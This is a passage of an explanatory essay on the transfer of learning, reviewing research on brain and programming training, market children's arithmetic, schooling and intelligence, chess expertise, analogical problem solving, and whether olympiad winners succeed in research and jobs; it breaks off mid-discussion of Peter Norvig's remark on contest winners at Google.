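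The 0.47 estimate is probably too high. Scherer and colleagues found significantly larger effects in studies whose control groups received no alternative teaching, and larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. The estimates for music and memory training showed the same two warning signs before they collapsed. Many of the studies also did not assign students at random, so the 2021 article reports only that learning to program was associated with gains in other skills, not that it caused them.

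Earlier meta-analyses raise doubts about how stable the estimates are. One from 1991 found an overall effect of 0.41 across 65 studies. An update in 2000 covered 22 studies and found a very large effect of 2.48 for programming skills but −0.13 for creative thinking, one of the skills that benefited most in the 2018 analysis.

So programming lessons probably help somewhat with neighbouring skills such as mathematics, though the effect in well-controlled trials would be below 0.47. Scherer and colleagues stress that teachers have to deliberately teach for transfer. Most of the people studied were also schoolchildren or students on ordinary courses. A contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics has years of practice, and none of these meta-analyses covers a trial that assigned students at random to years of contest training. Such a trial would be hard to run, since few students would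 agree to random assignment.

### Mathematics, logic and markets

Teachers have claimed since Plato that mathematics teaches people to reason. Schools rarely let researchers test this directly by assigning some students to study mathematics and others not. In 2013 Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis instead followed students in England who had chosen either mathematics or English literature for their last years of school. They tested the students' understanding of "if" statements at the start and again a year later.

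Although nobody had taught the mathematics students logic, they changed more than the literature students. They increasingly treated "if A, then B" as irrelevant whenever A is false. This is only partly a gain in logic, because someone who thinks this way avoids the mistake of concluding A from B but may miss the valid step from "not B" to "not A". The students had chosen their subjects, so something other than the mathematics may explain part of the difference.

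Teaching logic directly may not help much either. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues gave university students the selection task before and after a one-semester logic course. In this task, people see four cards and decide which ones they must turn over to check an "if" rule. The students hardly improved, even though the course had taught them to analyse statements of that kind.

Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children who sell goods in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom go to school or used to. Researchers posing as customers bought awkward quantities. For example, a customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the goods cost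 16 and 21 rupees, add these to get 37, and give 163 in change. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the 201 children got each transaction right by the second try, mostly in their heads.

The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, although nearly all had been in school when these skills were taught. When the researchers read a similar division problem aloud, only 3% could solve it, so reading was not the obstacle.

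In Delhi, the researchers also tested schoolchildren who did not sell goods. The two groups compared as follows in the last Delhi study.

| Task | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Real sale, or pretend sale for schoolchildren, against the clock | 85% | 10% |
| Spoken subtraction and division with no story | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about shopping, first attempt, no paper | 36% | 1% |

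The schoolchildren were slow even when they got answers right. Many worked out products such as 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding. Market children were more likely to use a short cut, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. That method relies on the same base-ten structure as the school procedures, yet the children did not carry it from one setting to the other. The researchers offered some children rewards, encouragement or hints. Encouragement made market children less stressed, but none of the three measurably improved their answers. Abhijit Banerjee told MIT News that the working children who also attend school "underperform despite being extraordinarily good at mental math".

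The children were not randomly assigned to market work, so comparing them with the schoolchildren does not measure its effect. The schoolchildren in Delhi, for example, had completed about one more grade on average. Comparing each market child's results across settings gives stronger evidence, because the same child succeeded in one and failed in the other. Other local children also provide a rough control group. In Kolkata, the market children's 32% on division was close to the 29% of fifth-graders in the surrounding state's villages, and in Delhi their 15% was close to the 18% in published figures for the city. If daily mental arithmetic helped with school division, the market children should have been ahead, unless work also reduced their schooling and the two effects cancelled out.

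This result complicates the usual rule that near transfer is common and far transfer rare. Both settings involve the same subject and much the same sums, but the purpose and form of the task differ. These are two of the dimensions on which Barnett and Ceci compare transfer studies, and changing them alone stopped most of the skill from carrying over.

### Schooling and reading

The strongest evidence that people can improve broadly comes from schooling. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They found that each extra year of education raises intelligence scores by about 1 to 5 points, or 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations.

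People who stay in school longer may have been more able to begin with, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only three kinds of study that deal with this problem:

- Some researchers compared people who had similar scores in childhood and then got different amounts of schooling. The gain was about 1 point a year.
- Some used laws that raised the school-leaving age, which made one year's pupils stay longer than the pupils just before them. The gain was about 2 points.
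- Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a grade apart. The gain was about 5 points.

The second and third methods come close to an experiment, because a child's birthday or a change in the law has little to do with ability. The gains also lasted into old age.

Sala and colleagues cite the same finding to support their own view, arguing that if years of demanding lessons raise general ability only modestly, a few weeks of exercises can hardly do more. This is a good argument against brain training but a weaker one against far transfer, because even 1 or 2 points a year could add up to a large gain over a childhood. Nobody knows whether the yearly gains do add up.

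It is also unclear whether the gain counts as far transfer. Schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic, careful reading and how to sit tests, and intelligence tests draw on all of these, so schooling may raise scores through many separate cases of near transfer. In 2015 Ritchie and the psychologists Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took a range of tests at about 70. The results best fitted the idea that education had raised scores on particular tests, not a general ability behind all of them.

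A recent trial in American schools shows how the effects of a broad programme can carry over to another subject. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed a reading programme that researchers had randomly assigned to about half of 30 schools. Children in the assigned schools had lessons in grades 1 to 3 that built up their reading through science and social studies. Because of the pandemic, the other schools also got the grade 3 lessons, so the trial compares three years of the programme with one.

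Fourteen months after the programme ended, the children who had the full version were 0.14 standard deviations ahead in mathematics, about the same as their lead in reading. They had started slightly behind in both subjects, so the true effect may be larger. The control group was passive, since its schools taught as usual, but earlier reading lessons are unlikely to have made children try harder on a state mathematics test more than a year later.

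Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading explains about half of the gain in mathematics. This estimate is less secure than the gain itself, because researchers randomly assigned the programme but not the children's reading scores. It is still plausible because the state test consists largely of word problems. In one, children are told that a manager ordered 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and must work out Thursday's order. A child who misreads the sentence may add instead of subtracting. A mathematics test like this shares many elements with a reading test, even though the two school subjects seem very different.

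Other studies have found similar effects. Gilbert and Kim cite a 2024 trial by Lynn Fuchs and colleagues in which reading comprehension lessons raised scores on mathematical word problems by about 0.5, measured right after the lessons ended. A 2025 study of California schools found that training and support for reading teachers raised third-graders' scores by 0.14 in English and 0.11 in mathematics.

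Early gains do not always last. *Effects of a 3-factor field intervention on numerical and geometric knowledge* cites a very large experiment in India in which preschool children played games involving quantities and shapes. They did better at mathematics soon afterwards, but a year later there was no reliable difference.

### Transfer as faster learning

Nearly all of these experiments test people once, soon after training. Like Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, they would miss a benefit that appears only as faster learning later. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that faster later learning is often the main benefit of past learning, and called it preparation for future learning.

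In one of their examples, fifth-graders and university students had to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group knew anything about the subject, and both produced poor plans, so a one-shot test would suggest that years of extra education had not transferred. When the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the university students asked about habitats and how eagles depend on other species. The university students could not yet write a good plan, but they were better prepared to learn how.

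Schwartz and Bransford had also tested the idea in an experiment. Some university students looked for patterns in simplified data from psychology experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter on the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. About a week later, all three groups predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had analysed the data and then heard the lecture did much better than the other two groups. Analysing the data had helped, but the benefit appeared only when students then had a lecture to learn from.

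The meta-analyses Gobet and Sala rely on measured scores right after training, not how fast people then learned something new. They therefore don't directly test the theory that training teaches people how to learn, which weakens Gobet and Sala's conclusion that the absence of far transfer refutes it.

The lecture experiment doesn't show far transfer either, since the students analysed data on the same subject as the lecture. To test whether training in one field speeds up learning in a distant one, researchers would have to train one group, give another an equally demanding activity, then teach both something unrelated and apply Payne's formula to the hours each group needed. For olympiad mathematics, they might test whether former contestants learn law or biology faster than equally able students who had spent those years on something else.

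## Why expert skill tends to stay in its domain

Training trials show that skills seldom spread to distant tasks, and research on experts suggests two causes. Much of an expert's skill consists of memorised patterns that occur in only one field. And even when people know something that would solve an unfamiliar problem, they often don't think of it.

### Chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move, and found few differences. Masters considered better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. But when he showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board, masters got almost every piece right and weaker players did much worse.

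In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They used positions from real games and boards with the same pieces placed at random. The table shows the average number of pieces each player put on the right square after one look.

| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game, 24 to 26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
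| End of a real game, 12 to 15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random | Under 4 | Under 4 | Under 4 |

The master did not beat the others on the random boards, so his advantage was not simply a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that he could hold only about as many things in mind as anyone else, but that each was a chunk, a group of pieces he recognised as a single unit. Someone who remembers 20 pieces and has room for five chunks must average four pieces per chunk.

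The researchers looked for chunks in the timing of players' glances and piece placements. In one task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers assumed that a player picked up one chunk at each glance. Pieces placed after the same glance were usually related in several ways, such as being adjacent, sharing a colour and defending each other. Pieces placed after different glances were related little more often than by chance. When players rebuilt a position from memory, pauses of more than two seconds divided the pieces in much the same way.

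The master wasn't just remembering famous games. In a further set of nine positions, he recognised the games that four came from, but he recalled those four hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%).

Later researchers found that strong players do remember random positions slightly better than weak players, although the gap is much smaller than on real positions. Chunks can also explain this, since a random board will contain a few familiar arrangements by luck, and someone who knows more arrangements will spot more of them.

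The National Research Council estimates that a world-class chess master knows about 50,000 patterns. These patterns are very specific. Players remember positions from real games less well when the positions are mirrored, so the patterns seem to include which squares the pieces stand on as well as how they are arranged.

Patterns also help explain why masters consider better moves. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, describe how players learn to link patterns with actions, in the same if-then form as the production rules that Singley and Anderson wrote out for text editors. A master who sees a certain arrangement around the king thinks of a certain attack. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon added the idea of templates, which are large patterns with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. For example, a template for a common opening might fix most of the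 pawns and leave a slot for the position of one knight. A player who recognises the template only has to fill in the slots, and so can store a new position within seconds.

If this is right, it explains why so little of a master's skill carries over to other fields. The "if" half of each rule is an arrangement of chess pieces, and nothing in a mathematics lesson or a business negotiation matches it.

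### A memory for digits

Researchers usually study masters after years of practice, so they can't tell whether a master's mind was unusual to begin with. Chase and Anders Ericsson avoided this problem by starting with an undergraduate of average memory, whom they called SF. He went from remembering about seven digits to more than 70 by turning them into running times.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how SF trained his memory for digits. A researcher read out random digits at one a second and SF repeated them. The next string was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He did this for about an hour at a time, two to five days a week. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth he began to remember digits as running times and his score jumped. He later used ages and dates for digits that could not be times, so 896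 became a very old man of 89.6 and 1943 became "near the end of World War II". After more than 250 hours over two years, he could remember about 80 digits.

Chase and Ericsson (1979) point out that someone who can hold seven items and uses codes to pack four digits into each should get stuck at 28. SF got further because he decided in advance how to group the digits. He would take several groups of four and then several of three, and when there were too many groups to keep in order, he arranged them into larger groups. Another volunteer invented codes that held more digits than his, such as 3:42 pm on 3 September 1965 for 9365342. But she had no plan for grouping, and after about a hundred hours of practice she was stuck at around 18 digits.

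When the researchers switched SF to letters after three months of practice, he could remember about six consonants. Even once he was using codes for digits, he almost never left more than six of them uncoded. Practice had therefore taught him a method that relied on his extensive knowledge of running, without changing his short-term memory. The researchers later taught the method to another long-distance runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of SF at the same stage.

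SF's case supports the suspicion that working-memory training teaches people to do a certain kind of memory test and leaves working memory unchanged. It is only one case, but it shows step by step how someone can improve hugely on one task and not at all on another that looks almost the same.

### The fortress and the tumour

Stored patterns explain why a skill doesn't transfer to a task that has nothing in common with the old one. But people also fail on tasks they could solve with what they already know.

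*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which doctors must destroy a stomach tumour without operating. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only two of Duncker's 42 volunteers found this solution, both with prompting.

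Before giving people this problem, Gick and Holyoak had them read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same moment.

The table shows results from three of their experiments. The percentages include some incomplete versions of the answer.

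| Before the tumour problem, people | Told that it might help? | Found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read no story | | 8% of 50 |
| Read the fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Read about a general who uses the same plan to stage a parade | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Thought of the general's plan themselves | Yes | 41% of 22 |
| Memorised the fortress story and two others | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Memorised the fortress story and two others | No | 20% of 15 |

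The last two rows are the most important. Both groups learned the stories in what they took to be a memory test, and both remembered the fortress story about equally well. The only difference was that one group was given a sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint. Without it, three people out of 15 found the answer, two of them only in part. Those two said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person saw the connection.

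These groups were small, and the effect of a hint varies. In another experiment, 37 people memorised only the fortress story. Of these, 43% found the answer before any hint and 76% had found it by the end. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the original experiments and a later set by the same researchers. They report that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story and no hint, and roughly another 50% once they get the hint.

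Solving a problem with a method learned elsewhere takes at least three steps: knowing the method, thinking of it without help, and adapting it to the new problem. People can fail at any of them. Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat adaptation as a separate step from remembering the earlier problem and working out which of its parts match the new one. In the fortress experiments, everyone who memorised the story had the method, but most failed to think of it. Adapting it was easier, but 13 of the 22 people who worked out the general's plan for themselves could not turn it into a treatment for the tumour, even though the instructions suggested using it.

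Olympiad contestants practise choosing a method without being told which theorem to use, but knowing that school mathematics will be enough is itself a large hint. Someone facing a problem at work may not think of mathematics at all. Researchers have also given the tumour problem to language models, whose training text probably contains both the problem and its answer.

### What experts notice

People who remember a story about a general can fail to think of it when they read about a tumour. One likely reason is that they remember it as a story about armies, and there is no army in the tumour problem.

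Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, showed how much such labels change with training. They asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The two groups made about the same number of piles, but the undergraduates sorted by what the problems described, such as "blocks on inclined planes", while the PhD students sorted by the law of physics that would solve them. The PhD students might put a problem about a spring and one about a sliding block in the same pile because both depend on conservation of energy.

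The PhD students took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. Their advantage here came from what they looked for, not from instant recognition.

Chi and her colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, and asked people to sort them. Two of the problems mentioned energy but needed conservation of momentum. A student who had taken one mechanics course put both under energy. A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 as the researchers had intended. A final-year physics undergraduate fell in between, sorting by law but keeping separate piles for problems with springs.

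The contrast between experts and novices is not absolute. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts judged problems mostly by the underlying principle but still made more mistakes when two problems looked alike.

Expertise helps people use a method on problems that look different, which is a kind of transfer. But physicists classify problems by the laws of physics, which connect problems about springs and sliding blocks and would not connect problems about fortresses and tumours. Mathematicians' categories may reach further, because the same mathematical structure can appear in physics, economics or programming. Even so, somebody first has to describe the problem in mathematical terms, and contest organisers have usually done that already.

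### When a familiar solution gets in the way

Prior knowledge can also make people worse at a task. In the water-jar experiments, most people who had practised a roundabout method kept using it when a short cut was available. According to Bilalić and his colleagues, when only the short cut would solve a problem, 64% of those with practice failed, compared with 5% of those without it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

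People don't become experts after an hour of water-jar problems, so researchers turned to chess players. Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 of them four problems solvable by a smothered mate, a well-known trick in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. The trick also worked in the next problem, but there were two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 players missed both. He then had half the players practise one of the shorter solutions and half the other. When they saw the problem again, they found the solution they had practised but still missed the other.

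The effect occurs even without recent practice. In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Only 11% of their answers were the better solution. Six other players of similar strength got the same problems with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of their answers were the better solution. The first group could have found the better solution, but missed it because they already had one that worked.

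Bilalić and colleagues found that when a familiar solution was available, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker, which is roughly the gap between an average player and the best in 700. Stronger players were affected less, though. This counts against the popular idea that too much knowledge makes people rigid. If that were true, the strongest players should have been the most rigid.

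The same researchers later recorded where players looked. One board, described in Scientific American, allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that every player quickly noticed the smothered mate. Their eyes then kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for it, even while they believed they were looking for a better solution.

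Experts recognize when a familiar move is a blunder and drop it, but they go wrong when the familiar move works and another works better. An olympiad would rarely expose this weakness, because a correct long proof earns the same seven points as a correct short one. A programming contest exposes it more often, because a familiar method that runs too slowly loses points.

### How rare is transfer?

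In his 1993 book *Transfer on Trial*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman concluded that most studies do not find transfer, which he defined as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* quotes him as saying that the studies claiming to find it had done so only "by the most generous of criteria".

The fortress experiments give him some support. About 20% or 30% of people solve the tumour problem without a hint, and that is the right figure if we want to know what people will do with their knowledge in ordinary life, where nobody gives hints. For that question, it is fair to object that people who solve the problem after a hint are following instructions, not transferring anything. The figure after a hint is better if we want to know what people are able to do with their knowledge. Much of the disagreement about whether transfer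 is rare comes from mixing up these two questions.

Detterman's definition of transfer as repeating a behaviour in a new situation is also odd. Under it, someone who keeps using the roundabout method with the water jars shows transfer, but someone who changes an old method to suit a new problem does not. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* makes a similar criticism with an example about scissors. Suppose one group memorises a name for each of several pairs, and another learns why each has its shape, such as the long handles that give more force on hard material. Given a new job and a new set of scissors, the second group should choose better, even though its choice doesn't repeat any earlier behaviour.

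Evidence from real work is more mixed. The anthropologist Jean Lave found that educated adults did not use school arithmetic to compare prices in shops, and she concluded that school learning does not carry over to everyday life. But their schooling may have helped them invent the methods they did use. Schooling seems to have helped Brazilian bookmakers in a similar way. They all handled routine bets the same way, but those with more schooling were better at working out what to do with unusual ones. This correlation does not show that schooling caused the difference.

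School principals also tried the bald eagle task that Bransford and Schwartz described. All but one, a former biology teacher, failed to write a workable plan. They suggested moving adult eagles from other states or raising chicks in captivity. These ideas suit wolves and bears better than eagles, which become attached to a territory or to the people who raise them. But the principals did not trust their ideas, and they asked how to win local support and which people they knew could help, which few of the university students had done. Their experience running schools helped them with the part of the problem that resembled it, but not with the biology.

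Experts can also do well just outside their field. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. The experts still won more, though changes to the game's deeper structure hurt their play more than they hurt the novices'. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a different game, so the result does not show that experts are inflexible in their own. They're right, but the result is interesting for transfer because the game is different. The experts kept most of their advantage in a game that nobody had played before, although some of their old habits hurt their play.

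### Routine and adaptive expertise

Two experts can be equally fast and accurate at familiar work and still differ in how well they adapt when the work changes. In 1986 Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who have learned procedures that work, from adaptive experts, who also understand why the procedures work and so can change them or invent new ones. A cook who has made the same sauce a thousand times may not know what to do without one of the ingredients, while another who knows what that ingredient does can find a substitute.

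The psychologist Max Wertheimer showed something similar with children learning to find the area of a parallelogram, according to the National Research Council. Some memorised a formula. Others saw that cutting a triangle from one end and moving it to the other makes a rectangle, whose area they already knew how to find. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms. Given unfamiliar shapes, the children who had memorised the formula said, "We haven't had that yet," and only those who had seen the rectangle could work out the area.

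Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive experts when conditions vary, when they are free to experiment and fail, and when those around them value understanding. Pressure for quick, correct results pushes people towards routine expertise. Olympiad training includes conditions of both kinds. The problems are new every year and a proof has to explain why the answer is right, but the syllabus is fixed and contestants compete for medals under a time limit.

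The distinction between adaptive and routine expertise is easy to apply after the fact. If we call expertise adaptive when an expert copes with a change and routine when they don't, we have explained nothing. To test the idea, researchers would have to classify people by how they trained or how well they can explain their methods, then change the task and see who copes. Wertheimer's comparison comes close, because the children had learned in different ways before anyone gave them an unfamiliar shape. But the unfamiliar shape was still a geometry problem, so even the children who understood the method showed only near transfer.

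## Why contest winners are often able in other fields

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, according to Sala and Gobet. That puts the average player ahead of about 69% of non-players. Yet trials with active control groups found little sign that chess lessons improve other skills. Both results make sense if the players were already able before they learned chess. Children who reason well are more likely to try the game, win early and keep playing, and many of the others give up before researchers test them.

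Psychologists call this selection. Professional basketball players are tall for the same reason: teams pick tall people, and playing doesn't make anyone taller.

To infer from a contest win that someone is able in other fields, we need to know that whatever helps people win also helps them elsewhere. Height, for example, helps in basketball but not in most jobs.

### Why mental abilities go together

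A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing someone's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other. At 1, any rise in one score comes with a proportional rise in the other.

When a few hundred people take tests as different as vocabulary, mental arithmetic and rotating shapes in their heads, nearly all the correlations between the tests come out positive. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 from the marks of English schoolchildren. He also noticed that he could roughly reproduce the whole table of correlations by giving each test a single number, which psychologists now call its loading:

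correlation between two tests = loading of one × loading of the other

If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, pattern puzzles 0.7 and arithmetic 0.6, vocabulary should correlate 0.56 with pattern puzzles and 0.48 with arithmetic. Three positive correlations will usually fit this scheme, but ten tests have 45 correlations, and ten loadings can reproduce them all only if the correlations follow a very particular pattern. Correlations from real tests come fairly close to it. The general factor is the single dimension that the loadings refer to. In a varied set of tests, it usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people.

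Spearman thought the factor was something real, a kind of mental energy that every task uses. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same table can arise without it. If the mind has 100 independent units and each test draws on a random set of them, a vocabulary test that uses 64 units and a pattern puzzle that uses 49 will share about 31. Their correlation is the number of shared units divided by 56 (the square root of 64 × 49), which gives 0.56, the same value that Spearman's loadings gave. A test's loading in Thomson's account is the square root of the share of units it uses, so nobody can distinguish the two theories using the correlations alone.

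In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated in a young child and then help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, which also gives her practice in reasoning. In their simulations, all the abilities became positively correlated even though they had no common cause.

The three theories predict different effects of training. If Spearman was right, practising one task need not change the general factor. In Thomson's account, practice that strengthens some units should help on every test that uses them, which is close to Thorndike's view that transfer depends on shared elements. Under mutualism, gains in one ability should spread to others, though perhaps over years. The near-zero far transfer in trials lasting a few weeks fits Spearman's theory most easily, but it doesn't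 refute mutualism if the spread is slow.

We can predict what a contest winner can do without settling whether the general factor is a cause or only a summary of past correlations, because both predict equally well as long as the winner resembles the people in the original data. The dispute would matter more for predicting what something other than a person can do. Whether the scores of AI models have a general factor of their own is a separate question.

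### Chess skill and intelligence

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies of 1,779 people. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that is associated with the other, so cognitive ability accounted for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. The correlation was highest for numerical tests, at 0.35. Although chess looks like a spatial game, the correlation with visual and spatial tests was only 0.13.

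Chess skill was less closely linked to reasoning among stronger and older players. The correlation was 0.32 in players under 18 and 0.11 in adults, and 0.32 in unranked players and 0.14 in ranked ones. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who trained SF to remember digits, argued that experts' acquired methods gradually replace general ability. Selection could produce the same result. If weaker reasoners have already left by the time players earn a ranking, those who remain are more alike, and less variation lowers the correlation. Ratings in the ranked samples did vary less than usual, with a standard deviation of 148 points compared with the 200 assumed in the rating system.

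These data can't separate the two explanations. All the adults were ranked and most of the children were not, and almost all the unranked players took a chess test while the ranked players had tournament ratings.

Full IQ tests correlated only 0.10 with chess skill on average, but that average rests on just six correlations. One of them, from an elite group of young players, was −0.51, and without it the average rises to 0.24. Bilalić and his co-authors attributed the negative correlation to the brighter children in the elite group having practised less. A child can get into such a group through ability, practice or both, so those who got in with less ability had usually practised more, and practice matters a great deal in chess.

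### From olympiad scores to research careers

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed the careers of all 4,710 people who last competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. They compared people from the same country and the same year. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, went with:

- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of earning a PhD in mathematics
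- 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations
- a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics

The last figure is large relative to contestants' average chance of winning a Fields Medal, which was only 0.2%. Ten extra points would more than double that chance. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. Among people with PhDs in mathematics, olympiad gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading departments. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018, 14 went to former olympiad medallists.

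Still, about 78% of the contestants never earned a PhD in mathematics, and olympiad scores alone explain only about 8% of the differences in who did. That is a correlation of about 0.28, close to the one between chess skill and cognitive ability.

None of this establishes that olympiad training made anyone a better researcher. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" for a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it came from nature, practice or both. The medal itself could also help, by getting a student into a good university or giving them confidence. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants who just reached the score for a given medal with those who just missed it, and found that the better medal made no detectable difference to their careers.

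That comparison rules out a large effect of medals but not of training, because people on either side of a cut-off had presumably trained about equally hard. Research mathematics is fairly close to olympiad mathematics, so some transfer would not be surprising.

Later achievement also depends on circumstances. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

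*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched contestants from five science olympiads with the winners of 126 major prizes in mathematics, science and engineering between 2010 and 2023. Former contestants won 107 prizes, about 5% of the total, and 82% of those went to former mathematics olympiad contestants. Most of this group's prizes were for mathematics, but 11 were for other subjects, more than former contestants from the informatics olympiad (10) or the physics olympiad (9) won in total.

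One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematical olympiad won a major prize, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful of the ten universities compared. The gap is a little exaggerated, because the university figures include students who enrolled as late as 2009, while the contestants competed no later than 2003 and so had more time to win a prize.

It isn't clear why the mathematical olympiad predicts prizes so much better than the other olympiads. Agarwal and colleagues found no prizewinners from the biology olympiad and only one from chemistry, although 66% of the top chemistry contestants they traced had earned a doctorate. They suggest, among other explanations, that mathematics contests draw from a larger pool because entrants need only pen and paper. About 18 million pupils take part in Brazil's olympiad for state schools, for example. Coming first among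 millions is stronger evidence of ability than coming first among a few thousand enthusiasts, even if both winners trained the same way.

All 126 prizes are in mathematics, science or engineering, so they provide little evidence about whether olympiad winners do well in more distant fields such as law or management.

### Test scores and ordinary work

Research on hiring covers a much wider range of work. It measures predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on something else. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research and estimated the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. For years, other researchers treated that as the standard figure.

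The raw correlations were lower. Employers can compare test scores with job performance only for people they hired. If they hired people with high scores, the low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation among employees understates the correlation among applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction and correct for it as follows:

corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

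Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. If r is 0.25 and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as employees', the corrected correlation is 0.36. If the spreads are equal, it stays at 0.25.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier researchers were wrong to apply the large correction to every study. Only studies that test applicants and then follow the people hired can measure u. About 80% of the studies instead tested people already in the job. Employers had usually chosen these people in some other way, so their scores had lost little of their range. When Sackett and his colleagues redid the calculation in 2022, the correlation fell to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive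 Ability* (2023) then pooled only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples.

| Estimate | Data | Correlation with job performance | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 20th century | 0.51 | 26% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 20th century, new corrections | 0.31 | 10% |
| *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* | 21st century | 0.22 (0.16 uncorrected) | 5% |

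Changes in work may explain part of the latest drop. The older data came mostly from manufacturing, and employers now also judge people on things like teamwork.

Some researchers dispute the lower figures. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which test scores correlated only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, but 0.65 with measured proficiency at soldiering. If that holds in other jobs, mental ability matters more for doing the work than for earning good ratings from supervisors, which are all that most studies measure. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for continuing to use the tests.

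Even on the lowest estimate, people who do well on abstract tests tend to do somewhat better in a wide range of jobs. Sackett and colleagues also say that mental ability is a very strong predictor of how well people learn in training. But assessments tied to the particular work are better predictors of job performance, with correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. By the same logic, results in a programming contest should predict how well someone will do as a programmer better than how well they will do as an accountant.

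### Contest winners at Google

Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, seemed to have evidence against even that. In a widely noticed 2015 talk, he described how Google had applied machine learning to its own hiring. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) quotes him as saying that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while people do better on the job if they slow down and make sure things are right.

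*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that most people can't program at all, so the negative correlation can't hold among people in general.

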